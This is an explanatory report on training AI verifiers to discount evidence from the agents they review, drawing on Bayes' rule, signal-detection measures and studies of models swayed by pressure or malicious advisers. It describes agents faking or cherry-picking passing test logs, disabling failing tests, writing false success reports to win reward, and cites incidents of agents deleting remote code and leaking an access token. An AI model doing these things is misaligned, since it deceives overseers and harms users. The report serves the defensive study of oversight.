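# Training AI verifiers to discount evidence supplied by the party under review

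## What an AI verifier does and where its evidence comes from

An AI verifier is an AI model or system that decides whether an AI agent's work is acceptable. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by editing files, running commands or calling other software. Developers use verifiers because agents now produce more work than people can carefully read. But much of what a verifier reads about the work comes from the agent that did it, which may be mistaken, careless or trained in ways that favor results that look good. Researchers study how much a verifier should discount such evidence and how to train it to do so.

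In an ordinary case, an invoicing program computes the wrong total when a customer has two discounts, and a user asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent submits a patch (the lines of code it changed), a summary stating that the fix works, a new test file, and a log that ends in "12 passed". A second model reads all this and must accept or reject the patch.

The second model is the verifier, and the coding agent is the agent under review. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its run: what it observed, what it wrote (including any reasoning before or between actions) and what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by telling the customer that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation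 exists in the database.

Ground truth is whether the work was in fact done correctly, established without relying on the agent's word. For the invoice patch, that means whether the program now computes the right totals and still does everything else it did before. Researchers who want to grade a verifier need some way to find this out, and they choose different ones:

- *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), which asks models to predict whether a patch will pass its tests, takes the label from an actual run of those tests.
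- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, labeled file and database tasks with checking scripts and then went over the labels by hand.
- For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR sent patches that had already passed an automated grader to software maintainers for review. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.)

These standards can give different results for the same patch, since code that no maintainer wants can still pass every test. A verifier's measured error rate therefore depends partly on which standard the researchers picked.

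### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right work that it fails. Suppose 100 patches arrive, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the verifier passes 10 of the wrong ones and fails 6 of the right ones. Its false acceptance rate is 10/40, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 6/60, or 10%. Neither rate measures the share of accepted patches that are wrong. That share is 10/64 here, or about 16%, and it would be higher if the same verifier were checking a worse agent. Either rate is also easy to reduce to zero on its own, since a verifier that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance.

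Papers often call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but they differ on which outcome counts as positive. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in training, a false positive is a false acceptance, meaning a wrong answer that earns a reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses the term the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and uses "false positive" for a false rejection, in which the classifier blocks a harmless action.

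*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) counts a detected failure as the positive because failures are rarer and are what a verifier exists to find. This is a reasonable choice, but it also changes the meaning of "recall" from the share of correct work accepted to the share of wrong work caught. The sections below use "acceptance" and "rejection", whatever terms the original paper used, because these words name the verdict and are clear under either convention.

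### What people use verdicts for

**Scoring benchmarks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks on which the grader accepts its work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model is given the bug report and the unfixed code, and the grader runs tests that the model is never shown.

False acceptances raise the score and false rejections lower it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such measurements feed into deployment and safety decisions, so these errors affect more than the leaderboard. NIST, the US government's standards institute, says exploitable tasks also make comparisons between models unfair, because they penalize models that stick to the intended task.

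**Giving rewards in reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that received high rewards.

Here a wrong verdict changes the model itself. As *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) puts the two costs, a false rejection penalizes the model for behavior that deserved a reward, and a false acceptance rewards it for being wrong. How much one error matters depends on the training method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common one, takes a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

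$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that attempt. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose the agent tries to fix the invoice bug eight times and fails every time. If the verifier rejects all eight attempts, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. If the verifier accepts one because its summary was persuasive, that attempt gets $A_i \approx 2.6$, and training pushes the model toward it and away from the other seven, including any in which the agent honestly reported failure.

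The result can be reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the task. This definition doesn't require the model to intend the exploit. When NIST assesses cheating on evaluations, it counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it did. Not every false acceptance is reward hacking, since a verifier can also pass an honest mistake that exploited nothing.

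Reward hacking exploits false acceptances, which Ray describes as regions where a model earns high reward without solving the task. Ray notes that a model can find such a region through repeated reward feedback alone, without access to the grader's code. Sanayei and colleagues warn that if a verifier takes the agent's claims at face value, training may reward convincing but false reports of success.

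**Reviewing code.** Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained to look for bugs and runs on every pull request inside the company. If it misses a bug, the bug may reach the product, and the risk grows if teams start treating a clean review as a guarantee. If it raises a false alarm, a developer spends time checking a problem that does not exist, and developers who meet too many false alarms stop using the tool. The authors write the value of a reported bug as

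$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ is the cost that a real finding avoids, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the damage that a false alarm does. They accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. For verifiers that give rewards during training they prefer the opposite balance, so a verifier tuned for one job may be a poor choice for the other.

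Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar reviewer, which comments on code changes but leaves approval to a person. That person can still catch a wrong verdict, at least if they read the code as well as the review.

**Watching deployed agents.** A verifier can also judge an agent's individual actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the human who would otherwise click "approve". Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

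In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a separate agent decides whether to approve the main agent's actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the roles are separate because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

A false acceptance here can be impossible to undo. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes examples from Anthropic's log of past incidents, including one in which an agent deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A false rejection interrupts work, and enough interruptions lead users to switch the protection off. Anthropic reduces these interruptions by returning the refusal to the agent, which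 can usually find another way to proceed.

Some verifiers look at the whole run as well as single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, then added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### Who could have written the evidence

In all four uses, the verifier works from evidence, and it helps to ask who could have written or altered each item. Self-supplied evidence is anything that the agent under review wrote or could have altered. Independent evidence is anything that the agent could neither write nor alter, such as a database state that the verifier reads for itself. The table below sorts the evidence in the invoice case, with one possible addition in the last row.

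| Item | Who could have written or altered it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | The user | Independent, if the verifier reads the original and not the agent's paraphrase |
| Code before the change | The project's developers | Independent, if the verifier fetches its own copy |
| Patch | The agent | The work under review; its comments are self-supplied claims |
| Summary | The agent | Self-supplied |
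| New test file | The agent | Self-supplied |
| Log ending in "12 passed" | The agent | Self-supplied |
| Result of the verifier's own tests on a clean copy | The verifier | Independent |

Although the agent wrote the patch, a verifier that reads the changed code is examining the work itself rather than a description of it. A comment in the patch, such as "handles stacked discounts", is only a description, and it can be wrong while the code is right, or the reverse.

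The log is easier to misjudge because it looks like something a machine recorded. The agent could have typed "12 passed" into a text file without running anything. It could have run the tests before its last edit, or run them several times and kept the run that passed. It could have changed the test settings so the failing tests no longer ran. In each case the verifier might see the same text.

If the software around the agent captured the log and stored it where the agent could not reach it, the verifier can be confident that twelve tests ran and passed. But the agent still wrote the tests, and if none of them applies two discounts to one invoice, even an authentic log provides no evidence about the bug. So a verifier has to consider both who produced a log and who decided what to test. The same is true of the rest of the trajectory. A protected record of a command is good evidence that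 the agent ran it, but the command's output may only repeat a file that the agent wrote a minute earlier.

Benchmarks often avoid relying on an agent's own evidence by checking its work in a separate environment. In *SWE-PolyVision* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the agent can run any commands in its own environment. After it submits a patch, the grader applies the patch to a separate clean copy of the project and runs its own checks there, so the agent's log of passing checks doesn't affect the verdict.

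Independent evidence can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a program read Python type hints. The hidden tests, which the agent had no part in writing, import a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions, so many valid fixes fail before the tests check what they do.

### Why a verifier cannot simply ignore the agent

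The obvious way to keep a verifier from misjudging self-supplied evidence is to withhold it, and some systems withhold much of it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from what the auto mode classifier reads. Removing the messages prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) scores patches using only the problem statement, the verifier's own material and the final patch.

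Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to withholding tool outputs from a classifier. For example, if an agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

In the invoice case, the agent might use its summary to point to the function that caused the error, or to admit that it never checked refunds. The test file might reproduce the bug in seconds. An admission of failure is especially useful, because an agent that wants its patch accepted has little to gain by inventing one. A verifier that ignores all this will take longer on each patch and will probably reject some good ones for lack of evidence that the agent had already supplied.

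Evidence supplied by the agent is often useful but sometimes false, so a verifier has to decide how much each item should count, based on how much more often such an item comes with right work than with wrong work. A verifier that simply believes the agent can approve a broken patch, since a confident summary and a passing log can accompany a broken patch as easily as a working one. A verifier that becomes equally suspicious of everything is stricter but no better at telling right work from wrong.

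## How much weight a report from an interested party deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, turns the comparison between right and wrong work into a number. In its odds form it reads

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid W)}$$

where $R$ means that the work is right, $W$ that it is wrong, and $E$ is the evidence. The left side is the odds that the work is right once the verifier has seen the evidence. On the right, the odds beforehand (the prior odds) are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the work is right than if it is wrong.

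Suppose that 70% of a coding agent's patches are right, so the prior odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 to 1. When a patch is right, the agent reports success 98% of the time. The weight this report deserves depends on how often the agent also reports success when the patch is wrong. If it does so 47% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.47, or about 2.1, and a success report raises the odds to about 4.9 to 1, a probability of 0.83. Out of 100 patches, about 69 right ones and 14 wrong ones would arrive with a success report, so about one reported success in six would be false.

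| Evidence | How often it comes with right work | How often it comes with wrong work | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the work is right (0.70 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success report from an agent that often reports falsely | 98% | 47% | 2.1 | 0.83 |
| Success report from an agent that rarely reports falsely | 98% | 3% | 33 | 0.99 |
| Success report from an agent that reports success regardless | 98% | 98% | 1 | 0.70 |
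| Pass on an independent test | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.96 |
| Pass on a test the agent wrote | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.73 |

Researchers measured the false-report rates of 47% and 3%, as the section on claims of success explains. The other figures are only illustrative.

The three success reports in the table could be identical word for word, so the verifier can't tell from the text whether to move its estimate to 0.83, move it to 0.99 or leave it unchanged. It has to learn the agent's reporting habits from earlier cases in which someone established the ground truth. In *Good News and Bad News*, a paper on the economics of information, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally probable in every state of the world. A neutral signal does not change any prior belief, even if it is worded confidently.

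Correct work passes the two kinds of test equally often, so the whole difference between 0.96 and 0.73 comes from how often incorrect work passes. An agent that misunderstood the invoice bug will probably write a test that contains the same misunderstanding, and its broken patch will pass. The useful question about almost any piece of evidence is how often it would also accompany a broken patch.

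Auditors have long used a rougher version of this rule. Under auditing standards, they generally trust evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company more than evidence from inside it, and evidence they obtain directly more than evidence they obtain indirectly. They also give internal records more weight when the company has effective controls over them. A test log that the agent could not alter deserves more weight for a similar reason.

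### Repeated claims, selected results and admissions

A patch usually arrives with several pieces of evidence. If they were independent, the verifier could multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose the agent claims success in its summary, in a code comment and in the commit message (the note saved with a code change), and each claim has a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Multiplying the three ratios would raise the probability above 0.95.

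That would be a mistake, because an agent that believes it fixed the bug will write so in all three places, whether or not it is right. The correct ratio for a second item takes the first as given:

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid R)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid W)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid R)}{P(E_1 \mid W)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, R)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, W)}$$

If the agent always repeats its claim, the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 0.83. The same applies to a hundred agent-written tests that all rest on one misreading of the bug report.

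Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose software that coordinates several AI agents. Their controller would treat each agent's message as evidence and keep a running probability, for example that a piece of code will pass all its tests. They name correlated evidence from repeated calls as a key limitation. They suggest, but do not test, several remedies, including recalibrating the controller against measured outcomes, passing fragile cases to a person, and "tempering", which means raising each likelihood to a power below one so that it counts for less. If three messages are perfect copies of one claim, a power of one third makes them count as exactly one. Real evidence overlaps only partially, and someone has to estimate by how much.

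When an agent chooses which results to show, those results can become weaker evidence, even if all of them are authentic. Suppose a test is flaky, meaning its outcome varies from run to run, and correct work passes it 95% of the time while incorrect work passes 20% of the time. If the agent runs the test once and it passes, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, and the probability that the work is correct rises from 0.70 to 0.92. But the agent could instead rerun the test up to five times and submit the first passing log. If the runs vary independently, incorrect work would then produce a passing log with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, and correct work would almost always produce one. The likelihood ratio would drop to 1.5 and the probability to 0.78, even though the verifier reads the same log in both cases.

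An admission of failure deserves more weight than a report of success, because an agent gains little from a false admission. The agent in the first row of the table omits a success report for 2% of its right patches and 53% of its wrong ones. If it admits failure in all those cases, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.53, or about 1/27, and lowers the probability that the patch is right from 0.70 to 0.08. A success report from the same agent only doubles the odds that the patch is right.

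An admission carries this weight only if it could count against the agent. Saying "I did not update the documentation" poses no risk to the agent if documentation doesn't affect the verifier's verdict, and it might make the rest of the summary look more candid than it is. The figures could also be quite different for agents trained to confess, which a later section discusses.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

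The likelihood ratios above are assumed. Economists have tried to work out what they would be if the reporting party chose its words to suit its own interests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this theory into models of "cheap talk", in which the speaker can lie without penalty, and models of verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

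An agent's summary is cheap talk, since it takes the same effort to write "the fix works" whether or not that is true. In Sobel and Crawford's classic model (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, the messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

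A textbook version makes the mechanism visible. Let the quality of the work, $\theta$, be any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The verifier wants to give a score equal to $\theta$, but the agent wants a score of $\theta + b$. Suppose the agent says "low" when quality is below some cutoff $a$ and "high" otherwise. The verifier then does best to score $a/2$ after "low" and $(1+a)/2$ after "high". An agent whose quality is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, so the score it wants has to lie halfway between the scores it can get:

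$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

If the agent wants only a tenth of a point more than it deserves ($b = 0.1$), the cutoff is 0.3. "High" then covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so it rules out only the lowest scores. At $b = 0.25$ the cutoff reaches zero, so every agent says "high" and the word carries no information.

When the verdict is simply accept or reject, the agent's report can even carry no information. An agent that aims for acceptance whatever the quality of its work will attach to its wrong patches any wording that gets its right patches accepted, as in the 98%-and-98% row of the table. An agent that aims to make the user's program work would have reason to report honestly, and its summaries could carry real information. Which of these a given agent resembles depends on its training, so a verifier can't deduce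 it from the theory and it has to be measured.

### When silence is bad news

Facts that the receiver can check need a different analysis. Milgrom models a salesman who knows several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may show or conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws or because the buyer can ask for a demonstration.

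Suppose a buyer initially assumes that any salesman who withholds data has an average product. Every salesman with an above-average product then gains by showing the data. The products of those who still withhold it are now worse than average, so the buyer lowers the estimate for them, and the salesmen with the best of these products gain by showing their data too. This repeats until only the worst product is left. Economists such as Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, call this the unravelling prediction.

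Milgrom's shorter proof starts from the fact that the salesman can always reveal the data, so any report he chooses instead must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who correctly understands the salesman's strategy cannot overestimate on average. Since the estimates are never lower than under full disclosure and no higher on average, they must be equal in every case, so the salesman conceals nothing that would change the estimate. The buyer enforces this with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is as unfavorable as it could be.

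The same attitude applies to vague statements. If a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. A verifier that reads "all the main cases pass" might likewise allow for failures in the others.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can examine only $k$ of the salesman's $N$ results, as a verifier might when a run is too long to read in full. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the $k$ best, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. A verifier that sees ten passing tests can use this rule if it knows that the agent ran forty.

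These results depend on conditions that AI agents often fail to meet:

- The sender cannot misreport. A log that the agent could have faked is cheap talk unless the verifier can check it.
- The receiver can tell when the sender is withholding something. In Milgrom's model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledges is an extreme assumption. A verifier that sees only the last log does not know how many runs came before it.
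- The sender has the information. An agent may say nothing about refunds because it never tested them, or may sincerely report a result that it misread.
- The receiver reasons strategically, and the sender expects it to. An agent's reporting habits come from its training, and if that training never punished silence, the agent may leave out good news as readily as bad.

The third condition is easy to put in numbers. Suppose the agent could run the independent test from the table, which right work passes 95% of the time and wrong work 10% of the time. The agent runs it with probability $q$ and shows the result only if it is a pass. The likelihood ratio for silence is then

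$$\frac{1 - 0.95q}{1 - 0.10q}$$

If the verifier knows that the agent always runs the test, silence lowers the probability that the work is right from 0.70 to 0.11. If the agent runs it half the time, silence lowers the probability to 0.56, and if it runs it one time in ten, to 0.68. Silence counts against the work only to the extent that the verifier has reason to think the agent had evidence to show. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves more generally that a receiver becomes more skeptical after every message, whatever its preferences, if and only if it expects the sender to have more evidence.

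In this case, the evidence the sender discloses also needs a discount. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) describe a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which a manager may not fully know what a firm is worth. In equilibrium, the manager discloses all the good news and suppresses the bad, and investors discount even the disclosed news instead of taking it at face value.

A verifier's designers can supply some of the missing conditions. For example, if they keep a protected record of every command, the verifier can see whether the agent ran a test, so the agent's silence about that test becomes informative.

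Another possible safeguard is a second party with opposite interests. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) find that a strategically sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition between interested parties to reach the truth. For a decision maker who is neither, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for some of what the decision maker lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For AI review, this would favor a second agent rewarded for finding faults in the first one's work. But the result concerns verifiable information, so it would not apply to two agents making claims that nobody can check.

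### Vigilance without distrust

Psychologists have studied how people handle the same problem in everyday life. In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues gave the name "epistemic vigilance" to the mechanisms people use to avoid being misinformed. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, summarize it as vigilance toward the source (is the speaker competent and well-meaning?) and toward the content (does the message fit what the listener already knows?). They stress that vigilance differs from distrust, because a vigilant listener accepts claims that survive scrutiny.

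Under Bayes' rule, judging a source means estimating how often it would make the same report if the report were false. Competence matters as much as motive, because an honest agent that misreads test output can have the same false-report rate as a careful agent that lies. When the rates are the same, their success reports deserve the same weight.

Basta and colleagues tested seven models by having simulated users dispute their answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. In some conversations, the user cited a textbook that the model could not consult. Compared with plain disagreement, the citation made five models more likely to give in and four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The citation thus swayed models by looking like evidence, even though they could not check it. More forceful wording had little effect on most models.

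The study also tested a prompt that told three of the models to change an answer only for a fact or argument that survived re-examination. Under claims of authority, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to a wrong user in 11% of conversations with the prompt, down from 97% without it. The model also accepted valid corrections less often, with the rate falling from 99% to 38%. The models in this study were defending their own answers, not reviewing another agent's work, but a prompted verifier could easily show the same pattern, accepting fewer false claims but also fewer valid ones.

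### Whether models notice a speaker's motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested more directly whether models take a speaker's interests into account. In their simplest experiment, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The second player, who had a noisier image, then either received advice from the first or secretly saw the first player's answer. In the second player's role, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further toward an answer they had secretly seen than toward advice, and further when the players' rewards were cooperative than when they were competitive.

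A second experiment asked whether models get the amount of discounting right. Its benchmark was a rational model from cognitive science, in which a speaker recommends an option according to a joint reward:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1 - \lambda) R_S$$

$R_L$ is what the listener gets out of the option, $R_S$ is what the speaker gets, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A rational listener infers from the recommendation how good the option probably is. A recommendation from a friend with nothing to gain should raise the listener's opinion of an investment a lot, while one from a stranger on a $1,000 commission should hardly change it.

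Wu and colleagues gave language models recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine from 16 speakers, who differed in their relationship to the listener and in how they were paid. They asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how good the incentive was for the speaker and how good the option seemed, then compared the third answer with what a rational model predicts from the first two. The correlation was 0.79 to 0.91 for the four larger models that did not reason at length before answering. It was lower for reasoning models, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

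The pattern did not hold when Wu and colleagues asked three of the models similar questions about realistic material, 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2 in every condition, and several were about zero. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, significantly in 8 of 12 conditions, but the highest was only 0.31. With that sentence, the models generally did better on the shortest transcripts than on the longest.

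These correlations measure only whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. The study had no ground truth about the products, so it can't show whether the model was right about them. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the failure is relevant to verifiers, because an agent's trajectory is much more like a long, cluttered transcript than a one-paragraph vignette, and nobody in it says what the agent stands to gain.

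### Following advice that the model can see is bad

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks with definite right answers. The four web navigation tasks required the model to reach a safe download through pages copied from real websites, some of which carried viruses. The ten online commerce tasks required it to pick the best of four listings, one of which was a scam. The ten code merging tasks required it to choose the one pull request out of four that properly fixed a security flaw, without being able to run any code.

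A separate model, GPT-5, advised the tested model. It had the right answer and sent a message at every step, which the tested model saw as a suggestion from an external adviser. The researchers instructed GPT-5 either to help or to steer the model away from the best choice. In one code task, GPT-5 was instructed to mislead and argued against the correct patch with technical-sounding objections about unusual URL encodings.

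An adviser recommends a next step rather than reporting on finished work, so it is not quite a party under review. Code merging is the closest to a verifier's job. There are also few tasks, so each web navigation task accounts for 25 percentage points.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the six models. The last two columns show the results with Robinson and colleagues' remedy, a "vigilance harness".

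| Task | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser | Malicious, with harness | Benevolent, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% | 71% | 67% |
| Online commerce | 68% | 22% | 92% | 67% | 72% |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% | 63% | 83% |
| All tasks | 71% | 31% | 91% | 67% | 74% |

Malicious advice lowered the models' scores by 41 points on average, and every model did worse on every task type. Being good at a task gave a model little protection. Across the 18 pairs of model and task type, the correlation between solving tasks alone and solving them under malicious advice was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance.

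The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The malicious adviser's recommendations averaged −0.47 and the benevolent adviser's averaged 0.54. So the models could often tell good advice from bad when asked, but followed the bad advice anyway. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, and suggest that training on human feedback may have encouraged it by rewarding models for satisfying requests. This is plausible but untested. The ratings are also averages, so they don't show that a model rated every bad action it took as bad. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave the malicious adviser's actions an average of only −0.17.

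The harness makes the model use its own ratings. It involves no training, only three separate queries to the same model:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action, giving a value $v$ from −1 to 1, without seeing the adviser's arguments.
3. A third chooses an action with no knowledge of the advice.

The software around the model keeps a number $\lambda$, its current estimate of how useful the adviser is. It treats $(1+v)/2$ as the likelihood of the rating if the adviser is benevolent and $(1-v)/2$ as the likelihood if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior $p$, and $\lambda$ moves part of the way toward it:

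$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(p - \lambda)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The number $\tau$ stands for how often the model solves such tasks alone. When the adviser's action and the model's own choice differ, the harness takes the adviser's if $\lambda$ is greater than $\tau$.

In commerce and code merging, the model makes only one decision per task. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, a single update gives $0.5 + v|v|/4$, which must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the harness should therefore always follow the adviser, and in tests at that setting it solved 0% of these tasks under malicious advice and 100% under benevolent advice. With $\tau$ at 0.7, close to the models' real ability, the harness overrules the model only when $v$ is above about 0.9. Most of its protection thus comes from a threshold that is hard for any adviser to meet, whether malicious or benevolent.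 Some good advice still gets through, and the success rate on code merging was 83% with a benevolent adviser, against 67% with no adviser.

If malicious and benevolent advisers were equally common, the figures above would average about 61% with no protection and 70% with the harness. With no adviser, the figure would be 71%. In these tests, then, the harness repaired the damage from bad advice but gained nothing overall from good advice. A verifier that learned which agents to believe, and on what, could in principle do better.

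Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simpler remedy, a prompt warning the model that the recommendation might be manipulative and telling it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct. The prompt raised performance to 49% under malicious advice and lowered it to 76% under benevolent advice. It made almost no difference against the malicious adviser on code merging. The warning beat the harness under malicious advice in an extra set of ten block-pushing puzzles, where the models were worse at recognizing a bad move. The harness relies on the model's own ratings, so it helps little when the model cannot judge the advised action itself.

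## Measuring whether a verifier is discerning or only strict

A verifier's false acceptance rate can fall because the verifier has become better at recognizing wrong work or because it rejects more work of every kind. The rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes, since a verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, provides a way to separate them.

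The theory assumes that each piece of work gives the verifier some amount of evidence that the work is right, and that the verifier accepts when this amount exceeds a threshold. The amounts form one bell curve for right work and another, centered lower, for wrong work. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, d′ is the distance between the curves in units of their spread, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If $H$ is the share of right work accepted and $F$ is the share of wrong work accepted, then

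$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z(p)$ gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, that has a share $p$ of the curve's area below it. For example, $z(0.50)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A verifier with a d′ of zero accepts right and wrong work equally often. A positive c indicates a strict verifier and a negative c a lenient one.

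Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of incorrect ones. Its developers could warn it to distrust agents' reports, or they could let it run its own tests. The table shows what might happen in each case.

| Verifier | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% of patches are right | Accuracy if 70% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 75.0% | 81.0% |
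| With a warning | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| With its own tests | 0.90 | 0.15 | 2.32 | −0.12 | 87.5% | 88.5% |

The warning halves the verifier's false acceptance rate but also raises its false rejection rate from 10% to 25%, so the verifier becomes stricter but no more discerning. Running tests does make it more discerning. Accuracy is a poor substitute for d′ because the warning raises accuracy for one mix of patches and lowers it for the other.

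The warning does make an acceptance stronger evidence that a patch is right, raising the likelihood ratio $H/F$ from 2.25 to 3.75. But it also weakens a rejection as evidence that a patch is wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/3 instead of 1/6.

The formulas assume the two curves are equally wide. If they aren't, a change in strictness alone can change d′. And $z$ is infinite at 0 and 1, so researchers have to adjust the rates of a verifier that accepts or rejects everything, for example by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. Estimates near these extremes depend heavily on the adjustment. This is one reason to publish the underlying error rates too, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends.

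### Users who are right and users who are wrong

Basta and colleagues had simulated users dispute models' answers, and used d′ and c to test whether the models recognize valid corrections or merely differ in how easily they give in. For each of the seven models, they started with about 1,860 questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. They kept only questions the model answered the same way four times, and used up to 150 it got right and 150 it got wrong. The users disputed the answers in the same words in both cases. $H$ is how often the model gave in when the user was right, and $F$ is how often it gave in when the user was wrong.

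GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were the most discerning, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every type of pressure. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral 3 models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the user's correction at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong, which was too often to estimate its d′ reliably. Ranking the models only by how often they accepted valid corrections would have almost reversed the order. When users claimed authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro accepted only 56% of valid corrections, while every model outside the GPT-6 pair accepted at least 88%.

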